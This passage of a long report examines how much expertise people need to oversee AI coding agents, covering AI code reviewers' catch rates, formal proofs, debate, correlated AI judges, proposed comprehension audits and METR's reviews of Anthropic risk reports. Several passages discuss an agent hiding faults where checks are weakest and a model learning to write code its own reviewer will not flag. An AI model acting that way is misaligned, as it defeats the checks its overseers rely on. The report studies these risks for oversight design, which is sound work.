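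## The view that tools and AI reviewers lower the requirement

Even a research lead who writes no code needs years of contact with engineers to recognise a bad answer. Scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided, might reduce how much a reviewer has to know. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes the aim as making people's ability to verify code grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. If machines found most of the faults and presented them in an easily checked form, a person with fairly modest knowledge could supervise a lot of engineering.

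### Finding an answer and checking it

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but anyone given the primes can multiply them in a split second and compare the result with the product. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and that people can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, although engineers need years to build it. The website is a weaker example, because a user who uploads a photo successfully hasn't checked whether the site leaks passwords.

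The averaging error in gradient accumulation is an example of a fault that a reviewer can verify even if they would never have found it. It stayed in widely used libraries for years, but once someone points out that the code divides by the number of micro-batches, a reviewer can confirm the mistake with two made-up micro-batches and a calculator.

### Tests, proofs, critiques and debate

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The reviewer can read the tests and their results instead of every line of the program. *I still care about the code* treats test code as the minimum that a programmer should keep track of.

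*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a plausible mistake by Claude that tests exposed. A developer was using the company's program for detecting copied code when it crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can use up a program's memory, and submitted a long pull request that rewrote the function. The crash stopped, but the program's output was empty and its tests failed. The real cause was that two files in the developer's project had names that differed only in capitalization, which a Mac normally treats as the same.

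The human reviewer had written the original function and knew that it would never call itself more than a few times. Someone without that knowledge could still have rejected the change because of the failed tests, though would have found the crash harder to diagnose. But the tests were useful only because somebody who understood the program had decided what to test.

Tests cover only the inputs that people choose, whereas a machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. An engineer states in a formal language what the code must do, an AI writes a proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. The reviewer doesn't have to follow the proof, only to read the statement. For gradient accumulation, the statement might be that however the code divides N tokens into micro-batches, the loss, apart from rounding, is

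L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on token i. Code that averages the micro-batches' means cannot satisfy this. But if the engineer mistakenly put the mean of means in the statement, an AI could produce an equally valid proof that the faulty code was correct.

Mathematicians have the same difficulty. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts how about ten thousand OpenAI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The agents took 88 hours, and writing the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and checking it took another 17. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim. The exact wording matters because the proof covers fluids driven by an outside force, while most people who mention the Navier–Stokes problem mean fluids without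 one.

Many claims in machine learning engineering, such as the claim that new data makes a model reason better, cannot yet be stated as theorems. For such work, an AI reviewer can write critiques and a person can judge each one. In 2024, OpenAI trained early models to do this by pointing out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* explains the idea by saying that it is much easier to judge whether a reported bug is real than to find it.

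By November 2025, an AI reviewer was reading every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories, and Trębacz reports that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. But when OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the comments, they struggled to tell whether a comment was correct if they did not maintain the code. Trębacz dismissed some comments on her own old code, then spent an hour investigating and found that the AI was right.

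In debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose they disagree about the total loss over 1,024 batches. Each states its total for each half of the batches. Because their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they divide that half again. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single batch, and the judge needs to check only that one. This works only if the systems disagree and the judge can settle the last step. If they disagree about whether an evaluation measures reasoning or memory, there may be no single number to check.

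All of these methods still require a person to specify what the code should do, choose checks that would reveal whether it does, and interpret conflicting results. In the case of the copied-code detector, the crash was gone but the tests failed, and someone had to recognise that the tests mattered more.

### When checking is harder than doing

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks people generalize too much from examples like factoring. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that these examples come from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. They therefore show only that checking is easier than finding when checking is already easy. His counterexample is whether a program ever stops running. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can tell for every program whether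 it will stop.

Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, gives a more practical argument. He expects most of the goods in his house, including his keyboard and refrigerator, to have flaws that he didn't know to look for and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate research to AI to have the same problem. A laboratory that doesn't know what makes an evaluation good could accept a poor one and never find out.

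One reply is that a reviewer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If they can't tell whether a program stops, they can send it back and ask for a proof or a simpler program. Similarly, it is hard to verify that arbitrary web code is harmless, so websites have users format comments in a simple markup language. A laboratory could let agents change training settings within fixed limits and require more expert review for changes to the code.

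The other main reply is that AI can do the searching, because people can easily confirm a security hole once it is pointed out. This is right about individual faults, but approving a change means accepting that it has no serious fault. One participant in the discussion objected that fixing reported problems one by one never establishes that none remain. Defenders of delegation answer that a meaningful chance of catching problems is enough. That seems reasonable when a missed bug wastes a day of computing, but it is much less reassuring if the agent may be hiding something, since it could put the fault wherever the checks are weakest.

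Wentworth's objection also partly applies to formal proofs. One complaint in the discussion under the later post is that stating what code should do in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code. But the relative effort varies a lot. For example, a formula for the correct average fits on one line, even when the code that computes it across thousands of chips takes many lines.

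### Why programmers could stop reading machine code

Few programmers still check the machine code that a compiler generates from a language such as C. According to O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, people now need to be able to read machine code only for a few jobs, such as writing device drivers. Some developers expect that the ability to read C or Python will rarely be needed either.

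The analogy is reasonable in that people came to trust compilers without understanding each translation. But compilers have properties that made this safe, and agents lack them:

| Property | Compiler | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defined input | The language has a precise specification, which for Java runs to 892 pages | A request in English can mean several things |
| Preserved meaning | Any unintended change of meaning is a bug in the compiler | Nothing guarantees that the code does what the request meant |
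| Lasting repairs | Fixing the compiler fixes the same fault in later programs | Correcting one change may not prevent the next mistake |
| Limited actions | It only translates the program | It may also run commands, delete files or start training jobs |

Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three gave the obvious translation, and none pointed out that it changes the function's meaning for very large numbers. Python integers have no fixed maximum, but C does not define what happens when an integer exceeds its maximum. The difference would seldom matter, and a human translator might not mention it either, but a compiler must follow the rules of the language even in such cases.

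Trail of Bits also considers it important that compilers are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Vando disagrees in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, arguing that a compiler that chose at random where to store each number would still produce correct programs, and that a language model can be set to give the same wrong answer every time. Vando seems right that determinism isn't what matters. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar makes a related argument for trusting agents, which is that computers already get dependable results from unpredictable parts, and programmers can run generated code and check what it does. Checking works when somebody can recognise the right result, which is difficult with a silent fault.

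A proof checker could provide part of the missing guarantee by checking each program an agent writes. But Vando points out that the request would then have to be so precise that it became a programming language.

Most programmers can ignore machine code partly because a few specialists still read it. Some cryptographic code must take the same time on every input, so that an attacker cannot learn secrets by timing it. Until recently, programmers had to write parts of this code by hand because compilers did not preserve that property. A compiler bug also made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025.

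### How much AI reviewers catch

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change merged, and people found the other half later. The AI reviewers could explore the whole project as it stood at the time, but nobody told them there was a bug. Three AI judges then decided whether any of a reviewer's five top-ranked findings matched the confirmed bug.

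The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source tasks, at an average cost of $2.97 a review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from a large company's internal repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. A laboratory's training code is probably closer to the internal repositories, because it is private and depends on conventions that an outside model has never seen.

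The paper also says that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, but this doesn't measure human skill, because half the bugs in the sample were chosen from those that human reviewers had caught and half from those they had missed. The figure of 82.1% for humans and AI together has the same problem. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the missed bugs, which people found after merging, so the total is 50% plus 64.2% of the other 50%. If the human reviewers had caught only 20% of the bugs in the sample, the same calculation would give about 71%.

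The 64.2% figure is more informative because it measures how often AI reviewers catch bugs that human reviewers missed. But the sample leaves out bugs that nobody ever found, which probably include many silent faults. The AI reviewers mostly read and searched the code, and even Opus 5 ran it in only 9.7% of its turns. Some relied on misleading descriptions of the change, which is a particular concern when another agent writes those descriptions.

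The catch rate of about a third in Anthropic's retrospective test is much lower, probably because those bugs had all got past the company's engineers and caused incidents. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* is more favorable, reporting that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But engineers may not have investigated every finding, so the share that were correct could be below 99%.

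It's also unclear how much the critiques help people find serious faults. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to report more minor issues, but not more serious ones, and didn't save them time.

### Which faults they notice

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents look for bugs in 20 whole projects as they stood at the start of 2025. The researchers collected 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents that audited an entire project at once found less than 1% of these bugs. When the researchers divided the files into small groups, the best run found 20.8%.

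At most 8.1% of an agent's findings matched a bug on the maintainers' list, but about 85% of the findings were valid. Most were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. An AI reviewer might be better at spotting a wrong average than at noticing inputs that a program fails to handle. However, the maintainers' list omits some bugs that matter, because users rarely complain about numbers that look plausible.

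Agents also fix defects much more easily than they anticipate them. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, gave 11 models 212 programming tasks in which the original human solution had introduced a defect that somebody later repaired. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% while also avoiding the defect. When the researchers described the defect, success rose to 91.2%. Popular code-review instructions did not help. A person who can warn an agent about the right problem is therefore very useful, even if the agent is the better programmer.

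AI reviewers do well on research papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.2 met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were about issues that no human had raised.

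But AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers. The scientists' comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses, including limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of long supplementary files and exaggerating minor issues. A reader who doesn't know the subfield would struggle to tell when an AI reviewer gets its conventions wrong, so the critiques may be most useful to people who already know the subfield well.

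*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared an AI reviewer with fixed checks, which are programs that apply the same rule every time. One check traced the numbers in scientific reports to their sources. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same false result. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25.

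Scientific code was harder for the AI reviewer to judge. After eight readings of each program, it had flagged 87.7% of the faulty ones but also 68.7% of those that passed their tests. It sometimes objected that a single step did not solve the whole research problem. When Dong rewrote the request to focus on that step, the figures for the same programs fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. Even at these lower rates, if one program in ten were faulty, about four-fifths of the flags would fall on programs that pass. Some of those flags may be justified, because the tests can be wrong, but somebody would have to read the code to find out.

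### Shared blind spots

A laboratory might hope to solve this by asking several AI reviewers and acting when most of them agree. That works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

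n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, although nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. People disagree about many of the sentences, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Kohli found much the same dependence among models choosing the better of two answers, but didn't test code review, where running the program can settle some questions.

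*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. It also finds that two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models, so using different models should help somewhat. When Trębacz described OpenAI's system, however, the AI that wrote code and the AI that reviewed it were parts of the same model. She warns that the model could learn to write code that its reviewer doesn't flag.

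Kim and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in AI reviews of papers. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Some of that overlap is harmless, because both AI reviewers may have found the same real problem.

A better response is to combine different kinds of checks. In Dong's study of 140 faulty data items, a program based on the data's documentation flagged 92 and the AI reviewer flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if they missed faults independently. The AI reviewer also flagged 2.9% of the clean items. A person with modest knowledge could catch many faults with this combination if someone had documented what the data should look like.

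No combination of checks can enforce a requirement that nobody has stated. Dong examined 57 faulty programs that none of the first three groups of AI reviewers had flagged, and two models judged that in 44 of them the written task did not determine the correct behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the models made that judgement after Dong knew the results, and one of the models had run the study. An AI could list the points that a specification leaves open and ask a person to decide them. That person would need to understand the purpose of the work, but not necessarily the code.

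### Who validates the AI reviewer

Somebody also has to check that the AI reviewer is good enough. A few experts could do this by planting known faults in a sample of changes, measuring how many the AI reviewer catches, and publishing the result. People who couldn't run the test themselves could then rely on the result. If they had to check every finding instead, the AI would save them very little work. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build such a test from the history of their own code, which would take account of the drop they saw on internal repositories.

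A small test can give too much confidence in an AI reviewer. A reviewer that misses one fault in seven has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 planted faults. The test would also include only faults that the experts had thought of, and the experts could easily miss the same unfamiliar kinds of fault as the AI.

Even experts may have trouble deciding which code is faulty. In a sample of 100 bugs from PROBE, a human rejected 12 as invalid and an AI rejected 17, but they agreed on only six. Dong found that some items prepared as clean examples had real defects, so some of the AI reviewer's apparent false alarms were defects the experimenter had missed. The experts would need to investigate such disagreements in detail, using the knowledge that the tools were supposed to make unnecessary for everyone else. They would also have to repeat the test for each new model, because Yang and colleagues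 found that a new model can catch more bugs overall than an older one but miss some that the older one caught.

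## The view that an organisation must prove its people understand

Once a few experts test the AI reviewer and everyone else relies on their results, no single person is verifying the work. One engineer knows what the evaluation should measure, another knows the training code, and someone else knows how often the tools miss faults. According to the last of the four views, qualification therefore belongs to the group, which must demonstrate it to outsiders.

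### Why one qualified person is not enough

No engineer knows every specialty that a change can affect. A team can cover more of them, but even a team of competent engineers can have gaps that nobody notices, because each member may reasonably assume that a colleague knows the parts they don't. Suppose a training run depends on 20 components, and for each one there is a 95% chance that somebody on the team understands it. If the gaps are independent, the chance that the team understands all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

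An approval doesn't reveal such a gap, because reviewers can approve a change whether or not they understand it. Asking them isn't a reliable test either, since people tend to overestimate how well they could explain something that works. Someone else therefore has to check whether the reviewer understands the change.

A reviewer also depends on things that only the organisation can provide. Even an excellent engineer can't verify an agent's work without its logs, or with only an hour to check a week of it, or if a manager can overrule every refusal to approve it. Supporters of the other views can accept this, because it is true regardless of what the reviewer has to know. But an organisation's understanding is only that of its people, so somebody still has to decide how much they must understand.

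### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose calling that minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep, while working with AI, for their oversight to be meaningful. A person below the threshold can still approve the AI's work but can no longer govern it.

A person above the threshold has three capacities. Verification is the ability to look for ways an output could be wrong, such as a step that the evidence doesn't support. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, without the AI's summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop the work or call for help. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, if an agent reports a two-point gain, a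 reviewer might know to ask for the standard error but be unable to work out from the logs how the program produced the score.

Keeping people above the threshold also has three dimensions. The first, verification capacity, is the only one that belongs to the person. The second is interaction that preserves comprehension, such as a tool that prompts the reviewer for the result they expect before showing the agent's result. The third is institutional support, which includes time and incentives for checking, and periodic tests without AI.

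This standard falls between the first two views. Software developers don't have to remember a programming language's syntax, but they must be able to reason about what should always be true of a program, how it can fail and why its designers built it that way. A research lead who asks good questions but relies on the agent to explain every answer would probably fall short on reconstruction.

Lin and colleagues suggest having software engineers diagnose a planted bug, trace the cause of a past incident or explain the reasons for an extension before writing it, all without assistance. They see it as a sign of failure if engineers debug only by handing the problem back to the AI.

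The paper reports no experiment and gives no number for the threshold. It argues that oversight tends to collapse suddenly, because AI compensates for missing understanding until something unusual happens. That is plausible, but understanding could also decline gradually, with reviewers missing slightly more faults each month. In that case, any pass mark would be a choice about how much risk to accept. In response to the criticism that the concept is vague, Lin and colleagues say they deliberately kept it abstract so that each field can fill in the details.

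### The comprehension audit

The comprehension audit fills in those details for AI laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to audit whether the people who develop AI understand what they build. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the audits for that certification check whether management processes exist.

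A comprehension audit covers a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. One contribution can include hundreds of commits (saved changes to the code) across many pull requests, or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results must answer for all of it, including the parts that the team's agents wrote.

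The auditors need a specialist's technical knowledge and the kind of introduction a new employee gets. They follow the laboratory's experiments, code changes and release plans, then choose contributions to audit at random, for their importance, or because something looks wrong. A team whose output has tripled while its reviewers write fewer comments would be an obvious candidate. The auditors read the code, results and records of decisions before they tell the team that its work was chosen. If they find good evidence that the team understands the work, or find little risk, they can stop there and explain why in a short report, unless they chose the contribution at random.

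The team then gets short notice of a meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They must say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work. For each important aspect, at least one person present has to give an adequate answer, and different people can cover different aspects. The required depth varies:

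| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The lowest tier requires contributors to know only what the industry generally knows. This makes the audit feasible, because nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. The middle tier is more questionable. A team could describe its evaluation code in detail but have only a general familiarity with the statistics, even though an apparent gain may depend entirely on them.

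Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the examination with a fictional team whose program tries out many training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The lead explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead says the program leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see this in the code, and a colleague finds that the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first without completing every test. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though people had reviewed every pull request and all the automated tests had passed.

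That fault is silent, and the auditors found it by asking a follow-up question. A questionnaire about the design would not have revealed it. The example is an illustration that an AI model drafted and the researchers edited, so it doesn't show how often real audits would succeed.

The auditors give one of three grades. A pass can come with optional advice. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a gap that is in a less critical area or that appeared when a colleague left. A failure results from a single critical gap or a pattern of poor understanding in an important area.

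After a failure, the laboratory must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have confirmed it. An executive is responsible for getting this done. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. A team that misses the deadline for the meeting faces the same restrictions until it attends.

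### How many audits it takes

Auditors can examine only a sample of a laboratory's work. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail. If the auditors choose one at random, it passes with probability 1 − f. If they choose n, and the results are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability p of finding at least one failure is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Rearranging gives (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − p, and taking logarithms gives

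n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f).

If 10% of contributions would fail and the laboratory wants a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, it needs ln(0.10) / ln(0.90) = 21.9 audits, which rounds up to 22. It needs 9 audits if 25% would fail, and 45 if 5% would fail.

The formula assumes that the auditors choose at random and that the results are independent. Real failures probably cluster, because a team that doesn't understand one contribution may not understand the next. In the extreme case, each team would pass or fail all its audits. If the 22 audits covered 11 teams, two each, they would provide only 11 independent results, and the chance of finding a failure would drop from 90% to 69%. Spreading the audits across more teams would raise that chance.

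The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed a third, the share of audits that reveal a failure would fall from 10% to 6.7%, and they would need 34 audits. Auditing suspicious contributions could detect failures faster, but only if the warning signs are reliable. The share of failures in that sample would also no longer estimate the share across the laboratory.

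Even 22 passes in a row would be weak evidence that everything is fine, since a laboratory with a 10% failure rate would get that result about one time in ten. If only 1% of contributions would fail, the laboratory would need 230 audits for a 90% chance of finding one, which would take more than two years at two a week. Comprehension audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, which is their main purpose, but could easily miss a single team that doesn't understand a dangerous change.

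### What law and licensed professions require

Other fields already set standards for people who oversee complicated systems, but they test different things:

| Rule | Who has to meet it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | A design that lets the people in charge understand and override the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use those systems | Overseers with competence, training and authority |
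| US bank guidance of 2011 | Banks that rely on models | Critics with competence, independence and influence |
| US nuclear licensing | Control-room operators | Knowledge and performance, shown in examinations |

The AI Act is the closest in subject, but it doesn't require anyone to pass an exam. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Article 14 doesn't make clear how much understanding is necessary. Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but largely lets the organisations decide who qualifies. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither article would normally cover an agent that writes training code, because the Act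 exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market.

Banks use quantitative models for tasks such as estimating losses on loans. The 2011 guidance asks for "effective challenge" to these models, which means critical analysis by people who know enough to find the weaknesses, are objective enough to report them, and have enough influence to get them fixed. The same description fits a good reviewer of AI engineering, but the 2026 revision of the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion leaves laboratories without a ready-made standard. It doesn't show that effective challenge would fail for such systems, because regulators may only want separate rules for them.

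Nuclear licensing is the strictest of these examples. Operators take a written examination and an operating test that includes handling events on a simulator, and they must keep requalifying. Bodkin and colleagues caution that such licences certify knowledge of systems whose principles are well understood, and that AI is less well understood.

By comparison, a comprehension audit tests knowledge, uses independent examiners and makes a release depend on the result, but it has no equivalent of the simulator. A team could explain its training code perfectly and still take a week to notice that a run had gone wrong. The planted bugs that Lin and colleagues suggest would test whether a team notices faults in time. So would replaying an old incident, since the laboratory already knows the cause.

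### What outsiders can see

A knowledgeable examiner can still reach the wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

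METR's evaluators worked from an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Access to these examples, rather than greater expertise, led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

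Even this access was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion but could not trace a suspicious example back to the code or logs.

METR had more access for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

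The public and private reports also differed in how confident they sounded. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was, though the statement wasn't necessarily false.

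Readers of METR's work face the same problem, one step further from the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion but can't check much of the evidence for it.

### Independence and the power to refuse

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Auditors testing what staff understand would need roughly this kind of access, but neither commitment mentions such tests.

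However, access doesn't make an evaluator independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some staff from AI laboratories. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

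The terms of the October review support the point about authority, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed some wording and details of method during the company's review but none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers had to rely on the company choosing not to use its powers.

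METR's record is better than the objection suggests, because it has published conclusions that Anthropic would probably have preferred not to see. It can also have some influence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May, it expected Anthropic to update the public version to reflect changes discussed in the review. Such influence is part of effective challenge by the bank regulators' standard, although METR can't stop a release.

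Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors who depend on a laboratory for money or continued access may hesitate to fail it. Their strongest remedy is to legally require external audits by auditors the laboratory doesn't choose. Qualified auditors would be hard to find, since few organisations have the expertise and the laboratories employ many of the specialists. An audit team inside the laboratory could start sooner and would know the code better, but its members would be judging their colleagues' work on a release their employer wants to ship.

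Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic concern that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control, so outsiders can't assess an auditor's opinion. Cotra would rather see the evidence published. The concern applies less to comprehension audits, because examiners have long experience of finding out whether people understand their own work. But the reports would be as confidential as the projects they describe, and the public would see at most a redacted version, so outsiders would again have to trust the examiners' judgement.

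### Cramming, blame and honest mistakes

Teams may try to study for the audit, or have an AI write explanations for them to memorise. Auditors try to prevent this by giving short notice, asking follow-up questions and reading records from the time of the work. Cramming can still be useful, since a team may find a fault when it reads its code. But if teams study only the contributions that auditors select, they will understand the sample better than the rest of their work, and the laboratory's measured failure rate will be too low.

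Staff may also take the blame for problems they couldn't control. Bodkin and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. To protect staff, they would prohibit retaliation, treat understanding as the team's joint responsibility and keep the results out of performance reviews. These protections may be hard to maintain when one engineer's answer has just held up a major release. Lin and colleagues would go further and match responsibility to control. If a role gives people no realistic chance of understanding the AI's work, the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the role or move the responsibility to someone who can fulfil it.

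A team can also understand its work and still be wrong. In another fictional example from Bodkin and colleagues, an engineer sees a six-point swing on a benchmark, reruns the test with a new random seed on a different machine and reports the second result. Under questioning, the engineer lists the possible causes but can't justify dropping the first result. The team passes anyway, with advice to analyse errors more rigorously. The grading rules separate mistakes of scientific judgement from failures to understand, partly so that people have less reason to hide mistakes.

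That makes the audit fairer, but it also means a pass doesn't verify the result. The maintainers of the libraries that calculated the wrong average in gradient accumulation could presumably have explained how their code worked, and they might well have passed an audit unless an auditor had thought to ask about texts of unequal length. A laboratory would still need someone to test the result itself.

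No laboratory has yet piloted a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial of at least 22 audits, with no binding consequences. Two auditors would work on it full time, for about 1,000 hours in total. Laboratory staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time needed to introduce the auditors and give them access to systems. The auditors would grade each team separately before comparing results, and the trial would count as reliable if they agreed at least 90% of the time.

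Agreement alone wouldn't show that the grades were right, because the same fluent answers could impress both auditors. If they found hardly any gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audit missed gaps that were there, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the pilot couldn't show which. A version of the imitation game might, if the laboratory secretly sent in a few engineers who had only read about a contribution and checked whether the auditors failed them.

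## What predicts that a reviewer will catch an error

An engineer can explain a program well to an auditor and still miss a fault while reading it. If the strict view is right, people who can do the engineering should miss fewer faults than people who can't. If understanding is enough, knowing the particular code should matter more than being able to write it. Engineering ability and knowledge of the code may both matter less than having enough time and looking for the right thing.

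Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software that people wrote, and much of it concerns security vulnerabilities. These resemble silent faults in that a program with a vulnerability usually runs normally until somebody attacks it.

### General experience

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, including some that would let an attacker insert commands into a database query. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

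Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may have found more simply because they were quicker to report a problem. A laboratory that ranked its reviewers by the number of faults they reported would partly be ranking them by how suspicious they were.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) warns that manual review could be impractical because it takes several people to find a vulnerability. For example, if each reviewer had an independent 40% chance of noticing a flaw, a team would need five reviewers for a 90% chance that at least one would notice it. Real teams would probably need more, since people tend to miss the same difficult flaws.

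This suggests that, among developers, years of experience are a poor guide to who will catch a flaw. It doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because the experiment included only developers. Someone who had never programmed would presumably have done worse.

A statistical analysis of past code reviews found that developers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Experience may not be the cause, since teams may give their most experienced reviewers the hardest changes, or too many changes. The analysis also found that reviewers were less likely to catch a vulnerability when a change modified more files.

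### Familiarity with the code

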